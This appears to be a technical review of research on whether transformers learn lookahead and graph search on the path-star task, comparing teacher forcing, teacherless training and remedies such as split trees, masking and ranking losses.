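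*Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search* (Ma and Sojoudi, 2026) proves a similar result for searches in general directed graphs, checked in the proof language Lean. A transformer with k layers, for k of at least 3, can choose its next node by checking what lies within 1 + 2^(k−3) steps. With five layers that is 5 steps, enough to cover the four steps from start to goal in the running example. With seven layers it is 17, enough to cover the 16 steps on a path of 17 nodes.

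### How shuffled edges complicate the routing

In k-hop, every hop lands further to the left, so the causal mask never gets in the way. Shuffled edges offer no such guarantee. The running example lists its edges in this order:

5→3, 2→6, 4→1, 6→7, 9→2, 3→8, 4→9, 1→5.

The trace from the goal finds 7 in the fourth edge, then moves left to the second edge to find 6, and then right to the fifth edge to find 2. The order of the edges doesn't matter if the model keeps the trace at the end of the prompt, because every edge lies to the left of that position. The model can do one lookup per layer there.

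Doubling is harder because the model has to combine links at the edges' own positions, which cannot attend to edges later in the list. For each pair of neighboring edges, it therefore has to combine the links at whichever edge comes later. For example, at the fifth edge, 9→2, it can use the second edge, 2→6, to record that 9 leads to 6. The later edge is sometimes nearer the goal and sometimes nearer the start, so the model needs a rule for each case.

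Frydenlund had the same problem when he wrote a RASP program for causal transformers. The program moves forward from the leading nodes one edge at a time, keeping a record of which leading node it started from and how far it has come. If the next edge on the path is earlier in the list, the program leaves the record in place and updates its endpoint, and if the next edge is later, it moves the record to that edge.

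In the example, the record for 9 starts at the edge 4→9, the seventh in the list. The edges 9→2, 2→6 and 6→7 all come earlier, so the record stays at that edge while its endpoint changes from 9 to 2, then 6, then 7. The record for 1 starts at the third edge, 4→1. The next edge on its path, 1→5, comes last in the list, so the record has to move to that edge before it can add 5→3 and 3→8. At the end, one record links 9 to 7 and the other links 1 to 8, and the model picks the one that ends at the goal.

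This program needs the start and goal at the beginning of the prompt so that it can identify the leading nodes as it processes the edges. If they come later, the start can be identified only by the several edges that leave it, and an early position does not have access to enough of the list to count them. The number of steps grows in proportion to M, as it does for a trace at the end of the prompt. That trace needs only one rule and works in either prompt format.

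In 2025, Frydenlund tested how much the routing problem matters in training. He interleaved the edges of different paths but kept those of each path in order from start to goal. The example could then read

4→9, 4→1, 9→2, 1→5, 2→6, 5→3, 3→8, 6→7.

Each edge now comes after the one that leads to it, so a single rule is enough. With this order, teacher-forced decoders that had failed on fully shuffled edges learned the task on small graphs. The model still has to connect the edges of each path, so the causal mask evidently causes some of the difficulty, though it does not make the task impossible.

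If each path were kept in one unbroken block, the leading node would always be a fixed distance before the end of its path, and the model could jump straight to it from the goal without tracing the path. Frydenlund wrote a RASP program that does this in a constant number of layers, regardless of path length.

### What dummy positions can and cannot add

Teacherless training does not make the leading node easier to compute, even though each dummy token's position has an internal state in every layer that the model can use for storage and parallel work. Only the first dummy stands at or before the position that predicts 9, and under teacher forcing the true 4 occupies the same place. The other dummies come after that position, so they cannot help compute the prediction.

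Extra tokens can help if they come before the answer. The doubling program described above depends on them, and Frydenlund suggests that models may need them to learn the task efficiently. Goyal and colleagues found in 2023 that uninformative tokens at the end of a prompt can improve a language model's performance on other tasks. On the path-star task, a dummy token placed after the edge list could attend to every edge, whatever their order, but the causal mask would still prevent it from using the results of later dummy tokens.

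Dummy tokens cannot add depth, because they all pass through the same layers at the same time, and each layer can use only what the previous layer produced. A four-layer network can perform at most four attention steps in sequence, even with a hundred dummies. The dummies can let it do more in parallel, by tracing from many nodes at once.

Writing intermediate steps lets a model do more sequential computation before its first answer token. Each written token carries the result of one full pass into the next, so the model can use one token for each lookup instead of one layer. *Multi-head Transformers Provably Learn Symbolic Multi-step Reasoning via Gradient Descent* (2025) studies path-finding in trees with such steps. To give the path from the root to the goal, the model has to find the path from the goal to the root and then reverse it. In the running example, it would write 7 6 2 9 4 and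 then 4 9 2 6 7.

Sanford and colleagues show that a transformer with a single layer needs at least k written tokens to compute k hops, unless it is very wide. Ma and Sojoudi show that two layers are enough for a depth-first search of any directed graph if the model writes down every node it visits, including the dead ends. They also prove that a two-layer network can learn to carry out such searches by training on suitable examples. The path-star task does not allow written steps before the answer, so the model has to do the whole trace in its layers.

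### A backward trace inside a trained network

The proofs don't show whether training produces anything like these methods. Brinkmann, Sheshadri and colleagues (2024) answered this for a closely related puzzle in *A Mechanistic Analysis of a Transformer Trained on a Symbolic Multi-Step Reasoning Task*. They generated random binary trees with 16 nodes and gave a transformer the shuffled edges, a goal at the tip of a branch, and the root. The transformer had to write the path from the root to the goal without any intermediate steps. It had six layers with one attention head each, a causal mask and 1.2 million parameters.

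They trained it by ordinary next-token prediction on 150,000 trees, and it wrote the entire path correctly for 99.7% of 15,000 new trees. This network therefore learned to find paths in trees under teacher forcing, while Bachmann and Nagarajan's models failed to do so in path-star graphs, which are also trees. But a path-star graph requires only one choice, as far from the goal as possible, whereas a binary tree can require choices at several points, including some close to the goal.

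Brinkmann and colleagues found the backward trace inside the network. The first layer copies the source of each edge onto its target, and copies the goal to the last position of the input. Each later layer can then look up the edge that leads to the current node and move one step towards the root. Six layers can therefore trace up to five edges, which would be more than enough for the three lookups that the path-star example needs.

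To test this account, they replaced the output of an attention head with its output on a different tree. The two trees shared the node that the head was supposed to find, which lay a given number of edges above the goal. If the head conveys only that node, the swap should not reduce performance. For goals up to five edges away, the network performed nearly as well as before. For more distant goals, the account still fitted the first four layers but not the last two.

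The network used other methods for those distant goals. While the last position traced back from the goal, positions that the network had no other use for, such as the commas between edges, traced back from other nodes in the tree and stored the resulting pieces of path. The last position could then join a stored piece to its own trace and move up several steps at once. A simple classifier trained to read the pieces from the internal states at these extra positions reached an F1 score of 93 out of 100, where F1 penalizes both missed and false links. Altering the states had no effect on paths of up to four edges, very little at five, and a large effect on longer paths.

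The last two layers also applied a rule of thumb, raising the probability of nodes directly below the current one and lowering that of nodes at the tips of branches. This helps when the trace has not reached far enough, because a node from which the path can continue is a better guess than a dead end. A model can therefore achieve high accuracy on a graph puzzle by combining tracing with good guesses.

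This network comes closer to Bachmann and Nagarajan's description than the argument about overwriting might suggest, because it builds up a stretch of the path at the last position as it climbs the tree and stores other stretches elsewhere. A trained network may keep intermediate nodes even though the task does not require it to. However, Brinkmann and colleagues analysed the mechanism only on edge lists ordered from the leaves to the root. They also used different tokens for a node as the source and target of an edge, which makes the lookups easier. They report that other edge orders seemed to lead to similar mechanisms, but did not examine these in detail.

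### Reachable sets that grow from layer to layer

In *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search*, Saparov and colleagues (2024) found a method closer to doubling. They trained transformers on directed graphs without cycles, in which paths can split and rejoin, to output only the next node on the way from a start to a goal. They measured each graph's difficulty by its lookahead, roughly the number of steps a model has to search from the start to know which way to go.

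The main network had six layers, a width of only 16 and no causal mask, so every position could attend to every other. It trained on 883 million newly generated graphs with up to 41 nodes. Performance depended heavily on the kind of graph used in training. In graphs with randomly placed edges, the goal is usually one or two steps away, and a network trained on these did poorly even at a lookahead of 5. The network was almost perfect on every kind of graph tested when its training graphs had no easy shortcuts and all lookaheads up to 20 were equally common.

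Six layers could not cover 20 steps at one step per layer. Saparov and colleagues traced how information moved between positions and concluded that the network searches from every node at once. Each node's position holds a set of nodes that it can reach, or that can reach it. In each layer, the position reads another node in its set and merges the two sets, which can double the distance covered. On the correct path of the running example, the sets could grow like this:

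| Node | After joining the edges | After one merge | After two merges |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 9, 2 | 9, 2, 6 | 9, 2, 6, 7 |
| 2 | 2, 6 | 2, 6, 7 | 2, 6, 7 |
| 6 | 6, 7 | 6, 7 | 6, 7 |

After two merges, the set for 9 contains the goal, while the set for 1 on the other path does not. Here the position for 9 holds all the nodes on the rest of the path, but not their order.

The analysis found this method in almost all the examples from the trained networks and not in an untrained one. The merges were often smaller than they could have been. The network had more layers than its training graphs required, so it did not need to double the distance with every merge. This may explain why a version trained on lookaheads of up to 12 could search to 13 and 14 but no further.

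Larger graphs made the method much harder to learn. For each graph size, Saparov and colleagues trained 14 eight-layer networks that differed only in their random starting values. The share that reached 99.5% accuracy in training fell towards zero as the graphs grew. On graphs of up to 31 nodes, bigger networks did not reliably need less training. Decoder-style networks with more standard ways of representing tokens and positions had the same trouble. Letting the model write out its search reduced the number of layers needed to three or four, but it still had difficulty with larger graphs.

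All these networks were tiny by the standards of language models, and Saparov and colleagues acknowledge that much larger ones might behave differently. A shortage of data is unlikely to have caused the failures, since the training graphs never ran out. At sizes where only some networks learned to search, all of them had the same architecture and could represent the same solutions, but they differed in whether they had learned one during training.

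## The view that revealing the answer prevents lookahead from being learned

A network can have enough layers to search a graph and still never learn to do it. Bachmann and Nagarajan proposed an explanation at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2024, in the paper that opened the debate about teacherless training. They argue that the true answer tokens in the input prevent the network from learning to look ahead. The network can use those tokens to predict nearly all of the answer without lookahead, and the rest is too little to learn it from.

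### The Clever Hans cheat

Bachmann and Nagarajan named the first half of this process after Clever Hans, a show horse that seemed to do arithmetic by tapping out answers with its hoof. The horse stopped at the right number by responding to involuntary cues from its coach, and its answers were wrong when the coach was absent. Under teacher forcing, the true answer tokens give the model similar cues.

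The Clever Hans cheat is to follow a single edge from the latest true token, as from 9 to 2 in the running example. A transformer can do this with little more than an induction head, an attention pattern that finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and copies the token that followed it. Networks also tend to learn simple rules like this early in training, which weakens the training signal for more complicated ones, according to *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why* (Noroozizadeh, Nagarajan and colleagues, 2025).

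The rule gives correct predictions, since the next node is 2 whenever the path has reached 9. More training data would not make the network less likely to learn the rule, because it predicts the next node just as well on graphs the network has never seen. Most known shortcuts in language models link the question to the answer, and they fail when the test questions differ from the training questions, for instance when the numbers to be multiplied get longer. The Clever Hans cheat instead links one part of the answer to the next. It leads to failure even on test graphs of the same size and shape as the training graphs, because during testing the network has to produce the leading node itself and then follows whichever path that node is on.

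### One target for the whole computation

Once the network has learned the cheat, the later tokens contribute almost nothing to training. If the network gives the true token a probability p, the derivative of the loss with respect to that token's score (the number that the network converts into a probability) is p − 1. For 2, 6 and 7, p is close to 1, so the derivative is close to zero. For the leading node, the derivative is −0.5 while the network is guessing between 9 and 1.

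The leading node therefore provides nearly all of the remaining signal, but that signal contains no information about how to find the node. Bachmann and Nagarajan call this node the Indecipherable Token. They suppose that the network builds its computation from a set of candidate operations, such as "find this node in the edge list and output the token k places before it", with a different operation for each k. Getting from 7 to 9 takes three correct operations in a row. If any one is wrong, the trace lands on an arbitrary node and the prediction is no better than a guess. A network with two of the three lookups in place has the same loss as a network with none, so training has to find all three at once.

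The network could have learned the missing steps from the tokens it now predicts by cheating. If it had to predict 2 and 6 from the prompt alone, training on each would reinforce a shorter piece of the trace that leads to 9.

Proposition 3 of the paper generalizes this. Suppose a task requires a sequence of l operations from a set C, and changing any one of them completely changes each of the first k tokens of the answer. Then learning the task from those k tokens alone takes time at least proportional to |C|ˡ. On the path-star task, the leading node is the only such token. With ten candidate operations, there are 10³ possible sequences for the three lookups on a path of 5 nodes, and 10¹⁸ for the 18 lookups on a path of 20 nodes.

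Bachmann and Nagarajan do not offer a formal proof, and they list several exceptions. A network pretrained on the same task with its steps written out might already have the right algorithm. A network biased toward repeating a single operation would have only |C| possibilities to try, because every lookup in the trace is the same operation. A parallel method such as pointer doubling might not have to be learned as a sequence of separate steps. On paths of three nodes, the leading node comes directly before the goal, so one lookup finds it.

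Small graphs also allow a kind of memorisation. A network that has seen every order of the edges could learn, for each order, where in the prompt the leading node appears, regardless of the nodes' labels. The running example has eight edges and so 8! = 40,320 orders, which means a training set of 200,000 graphs would contain each order about five times. Teacher-forced networks still failed on graphs of this size.

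That failure also fits the proposition poorly. A thousand combinations would be few for a network that trains on 200,000 graphs many times. A real network can compute far more functions than ten operations allow, but the proposition gives no way to count them. It better explains why the difficulty should grow steeply with path length than why networks already fail at five nodes.

### Teacher-forced networks guess the leading node

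Bachmann and Nagarajan tested three networks. GPT-Mini, a 12-layer transformer, and Mamba, a 12-layer recurrent network without attention, started from random parameters. GPT-2 Large, a 36-layer transformer, had already been trained on ordinary text. Networks sometimes begin to generalise long after they have fitted their training data, so the networks that needed less compute trained for up to 500 passes through the 200,000 graphs of each size.

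The table gives the percentage of new graphs for which each network wrote the whole path correctly under teacher forcing.

| Paths (D) | Nodes per path (M) | Guessing | GPT-Mini | GPT-2 Large | Mamba |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 | 50 | 49.8 | 48.9 | 48.5 |
| 2 | 20 | 50 | 49.1 | 49.2 | 48.7 |
| 5 | 5 | 20 | 19.1 | 19.4 | 20.2 |
| 10 | 5 | 10 | 8.1 | 10.3 | 9.3 |
| 20 | 5 | 5 | 0.0 | 3.5 | 0.0 |

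On the first four graph sizes, the networks did about as well as if they had picked a path at random and followed it to the end. They still reproduced the training answers perfectly, so they had memorised the leading nodes. For two paths, this takes one bit per graph, or 25 kilobytes for the whole training set.

To check for the cheat, Bachmann and Nagarajan gave each network a randomly chosen neighbor of the start as the leading node and let it continue. If the choice was 1 instead of 9, a network using the cheat would write 5 3 8, although the goal was 7. On the first four graph sizes, the networks followed the given path to its end in 95.9% to 100% of cases. But any network that follows edges would score high, even one that could also choose the right path, so the test confirms that the networks use the cheat but doesn't show that it does any harm. On the graph with 20 paths, all three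 networks scored zero. They had trouble fitting even the training data there, so their failure is not evidence for the proposed mechanism.

Other researchers have reproduced the main result. Yin, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *Semformer*, ran the released code on eight graph sizes with 2 to 30 paths, using pretrained GPT-2 models of two sizes, and all the scores were close to 1/D. Adding a few uninformative tokens between the prompt and the answer to allow more computation did not help. Frydenlund found the same failure in a smaller transformer trained on two million graphs. *Predicting the Order of Upcoming Tokens Improves Language Modeling* (2025) reports it on graphs with three and five paths. *How Transformers Learn to Plan via Multi-Token Prediction* (2026) reports it on graphs with two paths of five nodes and gives the same explanation.

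### Writing the path backward

Bachmann and Nagarajan also tested teacher forcing with the answer reversed, so the network had to write 7 6 2 9 4, which involves no choices. GPT-2 Large scored at least 99.6% on all five graph sizes. GPT-Mini scored at least 99.7% and Mamba at least 96.2% on every size except the one with 20 paths, where both scored zero. Frydenlund's transformer solved the reversed task in every training run.

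The networks can therefore read the edge list, join its edges into a path and generalise from 200,000 examples. Bachmann and Nagarajan also take the result to show that gradient descent can learn the right-to-left solution. But the reversed task is much easier than the original. Each token takes one lookup from the true token before it, so the network uses the same kind of rule as the cheat, in a direction where that rule solves the puzzle. The network never has to make three lookups before it writes the first node that matters, so its success is weak evidence that it could learn to trace the path internally.

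### Replacing the true tokens with dummies

Teacherless training is a more direct test, because it takes away the cheat and leaves the graphs and the targets as they were. Bachmann and Nagarajan obtained these accuracies, in percent:

| Paths (D) | Nodes per path (M) | GPT-Mini | GPT-2 Large | Mamba |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 | 99.9 | 99.9 | 0.0 |
| 2 | 10 | 0.0 | 98.8 | 0.0 |
| 2 | 20 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
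| 5 | 5 | 0.0 | 99.0 | 0.0 |
| 10 | 5 | 0.0 | 97.8 | 0.0 |
| 20 | 5 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

The results for GPT-2 Large are the best evidence for this view. On graphs with ten paths, the model's accuracy rose from 10.3% to 97.8% when dummy tokens replaced the true answer tokens in its training input. Memorising edge orders cannot explain this, because a graph with ten paths of five nodes has 40 edges, which can be ordered in far too many ways for the model to see them all in training.

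GPT-Mini's single success is harder to interpret. It came on the graph with only 40,320 possible orderings of its edges. Nearly all of these would occur among 200,000 random examples, so the network may have learned where to find the leading node in each ordering instead of learning to trace the path.

In the other 13 combinations of network and graph, teacherless training scored zero. Bachmann and Nagarajan report that in most cases the networks could not fit even the training data, probably because the objective is too hard without a simple rule to exploit. A network that scored zero may still have learned something, because a teacherless network that cannot choose between two paths will often mix them, while a teacher-forced one still completes one path and is right half the time. Lack of depth cannot explain all of the failures, since GPT-Mini failed on two paths of 10 nodes, which its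 12 layers could have traced one edge at a time.

The pattern of failures changed when Yin and colleagues repeated the experiment. Their GPT-2 Large solved three of eight graph sizes and scored below 2% on the other five. It reached 99.9% on graphs with 20 paths of five nodes, where Bachmann and Nagarajan had reported 0%. For that graph size, both teams used 200,000 training graphs and drew node labels from 100 numbers, but Yin and colleagues used a learning rate ten times lower. The original 0% was therefore probably due to how the training went rather than a limit of the method.

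Yin and colleagues attribute the remaining failures to longer answers, but their network reached 97.8% on five paths of 20 nodes and only 1.7% on two paths of the same length, where the answer is equally long and the graph is smaller. The smaller graph used fewer labels, but it is not obvious why that would make the task harder. Success seems to depend on details of training that neither team identified.

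It is also unclear which differences between GPT-2 Large and the other networks matter. GPT-2 Large is pretrained, and it is much larger than GPT-Mini and three times as deep. Pretraining alone does not seem to be enough, since Yin and colleagues found that a pretrained GPT-2 Small, about one-sixth the size of GPT-2 Large, solved only one of the eight graph sizes.

### Why the later nodes come first

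The order in which the network learns the nodes is a clue to how it finds the path. Bachmann and Nagarajan tracked GPT-2 Large during teacherless training on five paths of five nodes and found that its accuracy rose on the later nodes before the earlier ones. Noroozizadeh and colleagues saw the same right-to-left order when they repeated the experiment.

This would be expected if the network traces back from the goal, since later nodes then take fewer lookups. Bachmann and Nagarajan suggest that the network first learns the node next to the goal and then works backward, using each node to find the one before it. The position that predicts 2 cannot read the 6 at the later position, but both positions use the same parameters. Once the network has learned the lookup from 7 to 6 at one position, it may be able to reuse it at the other, which leaves one more lookup to learn.

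A network that searched forward from the start would have no obvious reason to learn the nodes in this order. But the order alone does not show the mechanism, and Bachmann and Nagarajan did not examine the network's internal states. They also point out a puzzle for existing theory, which mostly concerns learning from intermediate steps that come before the final result, as in a written chain of reasoning. Here the 2 and the 6 come after the 9 in the answer, but they still seem to help the network learn the 9.

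### Training on the leading node alone

If the cheat prevents lookahead from being learned by removing the training signal from the later targets, a network trained without those targets should fail in the same way. Bachmann and Nagarajan tested this by training GPT-2 Large to output only the leading node. It scored 50.2% and 50.4% on the two graph sizes with two paths, and 18.9%, 10.4% and 4.5% on graphs with 5, 10 and 20 paths. Frydenlund trained a smaller transformer the same way 44 times, on graphs with two to five paths, and it never learned the task.

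These networks had no way to cheat, so the cheat cannot be what keeps them from a solution they would otherwise find. The narrower case against teacher forcing is that the true tokens remove the help that the rest of the answer could have given in learning the leading node. They don't make that node any harder to learn than it is in isolation. Frydenlund therefore argues that the cheat does not explain why the goal alone is not enough, and he looks for the cause in how the puzzle is built.

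Wang, Nichani and colleagues (2025) proved in *Learning Compositional Functions with Transformers from Easy-to-Hard Data* that a related task is hard to learn from final results alone. The prompt contains k lookup tables, each pairing each of N items with another, and the network has to pass a given item through all of them in turn. Before each table, the item also goes through a hidden table that is the same across examples but never appears in the prompt. When k is a power of two, a transformer with log₂ k + 1 layers can represent the whole computation.

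The proof applies to learners that receive only limited-precision averages over the data, a common way of modelling gradient descent. If every training example uses all k steps, either the number of averages or their precision must grow exponentially with k. In practice, this means exponentially many examples or exponentially long training. If the training data also include chains of 1, 2, 4 and so on up to k steps, these requirements grow only polynomially. The answer tokens of the path-star task vary in difficulty in a similar way when the network has to predict them from the prompt alone.

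Wang and colleagues describe the leading node as essentially the end of such a chain, which starts from the goal. Their bound depends on the learner having to tell apart many possible hidden tables, so it does not cover the path-star task, which always follows the same rule. Noroozizadeh and colleagues note that most theorems of this kind show only that some function in a large class is hard to learn. But recent work has proved that one fixed function is hard for gradient descent to learn, namely parity, which is whether a list of bits contains an odd number of ones. Noroozizadeh and colleagues report that this result carries over to tasks in which a network has to compose several steps given in the prompt.

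Noroozizadeh and colleagues also found a version of the puzzle in which networks do learn the leading node when it is the only target. All the examples come from one path-star graph with up to 50,000 nodes, and the network memorises the graph's edges during training instead of reading them in the prompt. They trained networks to name the leading node for 75% of the goals and tested them on the rest. On paths of 6 to 10 steps, accuracy reached 100% in the best cases.

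The network's embeddings make this possible. As it memorised the edges, the goal and the leading node of each path came to have similar vectors, even though the two never appeared together as an edge. The network could then find the leading node by comparing the goal's vector with those of the start's neighbors, which takes one step instead of ten. When Noroozizadeh and colleagues froze the embeddings so that they could not adapt to the graph, the networks failed. This method does not work on the original puzzle, which gives each graph new random labels. But the result shows that Proposition 3's assumption, that a network must learn a long chain of links one operation at a time, does not always hold.

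### Addition and storytelling

Bachmann and Nagarajan looked for the same effect in addition, where the first digit of the answer can depend on the last digits of the numbers added. For example, 457 + 542 = 0999 but 457 + 543 = 1000. They trained GPT-Mini to add three-digit numbers with the answer in the usual order, in reverse order, and in the usual order with dummies in place of the true digits. The network needed fewer examples to learn with dummies than with ordinary teacher forcing, and slightly fewer still with the answer reversed.

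They suggest that the network uses the leading digits of the true answer as a clue to the later ones. For example, when two random single digits are added, the units digit of the sum is 0 in 20% of cases if the tens digit is 1, but in only about 2% of cases if the tens digit is 0. This clue is much weaker than an edge in a path-star graph, which completely determines the next node. Hiding the answer also helped less with addition. It made the network learn faster, whereas on path-star graphs it let the network solve a task on which it had been guessing. The experiment is consistent with a partial form of the cheat, but Bachmann and Nagarajan could not identify the rule that the network used.

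Their most ambitious example is storytelling. In the sample plot, Alex and Bob are friends who want to defeat an evil king. Bob unexpectedly turns on Alex and loses the fight. He then reveals that he was a double agent under orders to attack, and that he failed on purpose. He also tells Alex the secret that lets Alex defeat the king. The storyteller needs to have this explanation in mind before writing the betrayal.

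Bachmann and Nagarajan conjecture that a teacher-forced model would learn to predict the explanation from the betrayal and the confession, which are already in its input. The explanation would then no longer help the model learn how to set up a betrayal, and the model would write arbitrary twists and force a resolution onto them afterwards. They did not test this, and they say it is unclear whether the failure extends to ordinary text generation. Other researchers have since run experiments on open-ended text.

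The analogy with the path-star task is loose because the end of a story remains uncertain even to a reader who has seen everything before it. In the path-star task, an edge lookup predicts the next node with certainty, so the loss on that node falls to zero. The end of a story continues to contribute to the loss, and the model may still learn something from it about how stories fit together. Ordinary text also may not have an easy direction. Reversing the answer made the path-star task almost trivial, but Bachmann and Nagarajan cite a 2024 study by Papadopoulos and colleagues in which language models predicted natural text less well when reading it backward.

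## The view that the task's construction is at fault

Frydenlund accepts that plain teacher forcing fails on the path-star task and that the network learns the Clever Hans cheat. He argues that the fault lies in how Bachmann and Nagarajan constructed the task, not in next-token prediction. If the training examples also reward shorter pieces of the backward trace, a teacher-forced network can learn to choose the leading node, even though it still uses the cheat for the rest of the path.

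### Supervision adulteration

What a network learns from a target depends on the input available when it predicts that target. In the running example, neither the true 9 in the input nor the edge 9→2 in the prompt would reveal the next token by itself, but together they make the target 2 trivial to predict. Frydenlund calls this supervision adulteration, where excess information in the input causes a target to train the network on a much easier task than the intended one. He sees the same flaw in training a model to count by showing it runs of consecutive numbers, because each number can be predicted from the one before it.

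Bachmann and Nagarajan give much the same account up to this point, and their remedy is to remove the cheat. Frydenlund thinks the network mainly needs practice on shorter versions of the trace, whether or not the cheat is available. Finding each node takes one more lookup than finding the node after it, so a network that can find 6 from the goal has only one more lookup to learn for 2, and then one more for 9. He calls this subtask decomposition. Teacherless training provides it by making the network predict 2 and 6 from the prompt alone, and he thinks this is why the method works when it does.

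To test the idea, Frydenlund trained small decoders with eight layers and two attention heads. Each network trained on 100 million examples generated at random during training, whereas Bachmann and Nagarajan had reused a fixed set. For each graph size, he ran five trials with different random seeds and counted a trial as a success if the network wrote more than 95% of the test paths correctly.

Without any remedy, all 40 trials failed on graphs with two to five paths of five or seven nodes. Replacing the fixed training set with freshly generated examples is therefore not enough to make the task learnable.

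### Nearer goals and mixed lengths

One remedy changes only the goal named in the training prompt. The goal is normally the last node of the path, 7 in the example, but here it is a random node on the path other than the start. The answer is still the whole path. If the goal is 9, the network can copy it as the leading node. If the goal is 2, finding the leading node takes one lookup, and if it is 6, two. Test prompts still name the last node. The training input still contains all the true answer tokens, so the cheat works as well as before, but 16 of 20 trials on five-node paths succeeded.

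Frydenlund found this remedy while testing his suspicion that the task is hard because the whole answer depends on a single token of the prompt. Parity, which is also hard to learn, has a similar property, since flipping any one bit changes the result. If this dependence were the cause, naming several nodes of the path in the prompt should have helped more than naming one, but it helped less.

Mixing path lengths provides the same kind of practice. On a path of two nodes, the leading node is the goal, and each additional node adds one lookup. Training on lengths from two to five succeeded in all 20 trials. The test graphs also had mixed lengths, but a network that could only guess on the five-node paths would have scored at most 87.5%, which is below the threshold for success. Varying the number of paths while keeping their length at five never succeeded. This fits Frydenlund's explanation,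 because removing a path does not shorten the trace on the others.

### Split trees

The third change is to the shape of the training graphs. In a split tree, the branch that contains the goal can fork, and the answer lists every node of that branch, with the goal last. Suppose the edges on the goal's side of the example were 4→9, 9→2, 9→6 and 6→7. The answer would still be 4 9 2 6 7, but the network would have to choose between 2 and 6 after the 9. Since the goal has to come last, the right choice is 2, which does not lead to 7. The network can find this with a single lookup, from 7 back to 6. The fork is in effect a small path-star puzzle inside the larger one. The cheat also fails at the step from 2 to 6, because no edge connects them.

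Networks trained mostly on split trees solved ordinary path-star graphs with five-node paths in all 20 trials, even though training on the test task itself had failed. The forks may not be the only reason. They also bring the goal closer to the start, so the network practices on shorter traces, much as it does when trained on mixed lengths.

A looser kind of tree, which allowed several forks in one branch to have equally valid continuations, worked less well. The targets divided the probability among those continuations. The network did clearly better than guessing in 37 of 40 trials but succeeded in only 9. Frydenlund suspects that these targets teach the network to spread its probability over the nodes after a fork, as a failing network does with the leading nodes.

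### Masking and ranking

If masking hides the 4, the 9 and the 2, the network can predict 6 only by tracing back one edge from the goal. If it hides the 9 but not the 4, the network must trace back two edges from the goal to predict 2. But if the 9 is visible and the 2 is hidden, the network can instead reach 6 by following two edges forward, and it is unclear how much this helps it learn to trace backward. Hiding some tokens and replacing others with random nodes worked somewhat better on longer paths than hiding alone.

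Frydenlund also proposed a new loss, ranking-into-the-future, which he added to the ordinary one during training. At every position, the network gives each node a score, and the scores have to follow the order of the remaining path, with the nodes of other paths at the bottom. At the position that predicts 9, the correct ranking is

9 > 2 > 6 > 7 > all of 1, 5, 3 and 8.

For every node a that should rank above a node b, the loss is max(0, 1 − (sₐ − s_b)), where s is the score, so the loss is zero when a's score exceeds b's by at least 1. This example has 22 such pairs: 6 among the nodes of the correct path, and 16 that pair one of those nodes with a node on the other path. Placing 6 above 3 takes one lookup back from the goal, placing 2 above 5 takes two, and placing 9 above 1 takes three. The model is therefore trained on short traces at the same position that has to predict the leading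 node.

This was the most successful remedy, and it leaves every true token in the input. Simpler losses that spread the target probability over the remaining nodes of the path did worse on paths of nine or more nodes. In *Predicting the Order of Upcoming Tokens Improves Language Modeling*, a related loss was the only method tested that reached perfect accuracy on the largest star graph, with five paths.

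### Ordering the edges

The last remedy is the interleaved edge list that keeps each path's edges in order from start to goal. It removes the need for a second routing rule without creating an easier subtask. Networks that solved the task with this list still used the cheat for the nodes after the leading one.

Ordering and masking seem to help with different difficulties. On graphs with five paths of nine nodes, masking alone failed in every trial, while masking with ordered edges succeeded in three of five.

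The table shows the number of successful trials for each remedy, pooled over graphs with two to five paths. A smaller total number of trials means Frydenlund tested fewer path counts, and a dash means he reported no trials.

| Change to training | M = 5 | M = 7 | M = 9 | M = 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0/20 | 0/20 | – | – |
| Nearer goals | 16/20 | 12/20 | – | – |
| Mixed lengths, up to M | 20/20 | 4/20 | 3/20 | 0/5 |
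| Split trees | 20/20 | 12/20 | 4/20 | 0/20 |
| Hiding random answer tokens | 17/20 | 9/20 | 2/20 | – |
| Ranking-into-the-future | 19/20 | 17/20 | 18/20 | 13/20 |
| Ordered edges | 18/20 | 8/20 | 2/10 | 0/10 |

None of the remedies scaled well. More paths also made the task harder. With nearer goals and paths of seven nodes, all five trials succeeded on graphs with two paths, but only two trials succeeded on graphs with five paths. Some failed trials might have succeeded with more training. When Frydenlund used ranking on graphs with five paths of 12 nodes, every network did clearly better than guessing, but none reached 95%. Saparov and colleagues had similar trouble with larger graphs of other shapes, so the star shape is unlikely to be the only reason for the difficulty.

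### Scratchpads that did not help

A scratchpad is text that the model writes before its answer. Writing the path in reverse in the scratchpad makes the task easy, but it also gives the model the exact method for solving it. Frydenlund wanted to know whether less specific scratchpads would help.

In one design, the network first pairs the leading node of each path with the node at its end. For the running example, with the pairs sorted numerically by leading node, it would write 1 8 9 7. It then only has to find the pair that ends with the goal. Frydenlund tried four versions, which differed in whether the leading node or the end node came first in each pair and in which of the two the pairs were sorted by. On paths of five nodes, 4 of 80 trials succeeded, all on graphs with two paths.

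The networks learned half of the scratchpad. When the leading nodes determined the order, the networks listed those nodes correctly, since an edge from the start identifies each one. But after writing 1, a network could not identify 8 as the end of that path. On graphs with four paths, it got the first end right a quarter of the time, by chance. Each end it wrote left one fewer to choose from, so its chance of being correct rose to a third, then a half, and the last end was certain.

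Following the edges from 1 to 5, then 3, then 8 involves no choice. Frydenlund concludes that the hard part of the task is rebuilding a path from shuffled edges, not choosing between paths, and he doubts that the task tests planning.

These failures also support Bachmann and Nagarajan's claim that a network cannot easily learn several lookups in a row from a single target, since the end of a path is another such target. But they undermine the part of the argument that generalizes from this puzzle to planning. A storyteller, for example, has many choices to make but does not have to reassemble the plot from a shuffled list of links.

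In another design, the network lists the nodes of the correct path in any order before writing the path. This worked in 38 of 40 trials on paths of five and seven nodes, but in only 7 of 20 on paths of nine. The networks never settled on the reverse order, which would have made the task easy, but the loss penalised any preference for that order because the targets gave equal probability to every node not yet listed. The experiment was therefore not a fair test of whether networks find simple solutions without direct supervision, though Frydenlund takes the result as a sign that they do not.

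### How much of the original claim survives

Bachmann and Nagarajan stated their claim cautiously, writing in a passage Frydenlund quotes that the cheat makes the true solution "harder or potentially intractable" to learn from the remaining tokens. Of the exceptions they listed, the closest to Frydenlund's results is a network biased toward repeating one operation, since a network that has learned one lookup from an easy example may only need to repeat it on a harder one.

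Masking and ranking are weak evidence against the proponents of teacherless training. Masking is a milder form of teacherless training because it withholds some of the true tokens, and ranking adds targets beyond the next token. Frydenlund counts masking as standard training because practitioners often drop input tokens to prevent overfitting, but he concedes that ranking goes beyond next-token prediction.

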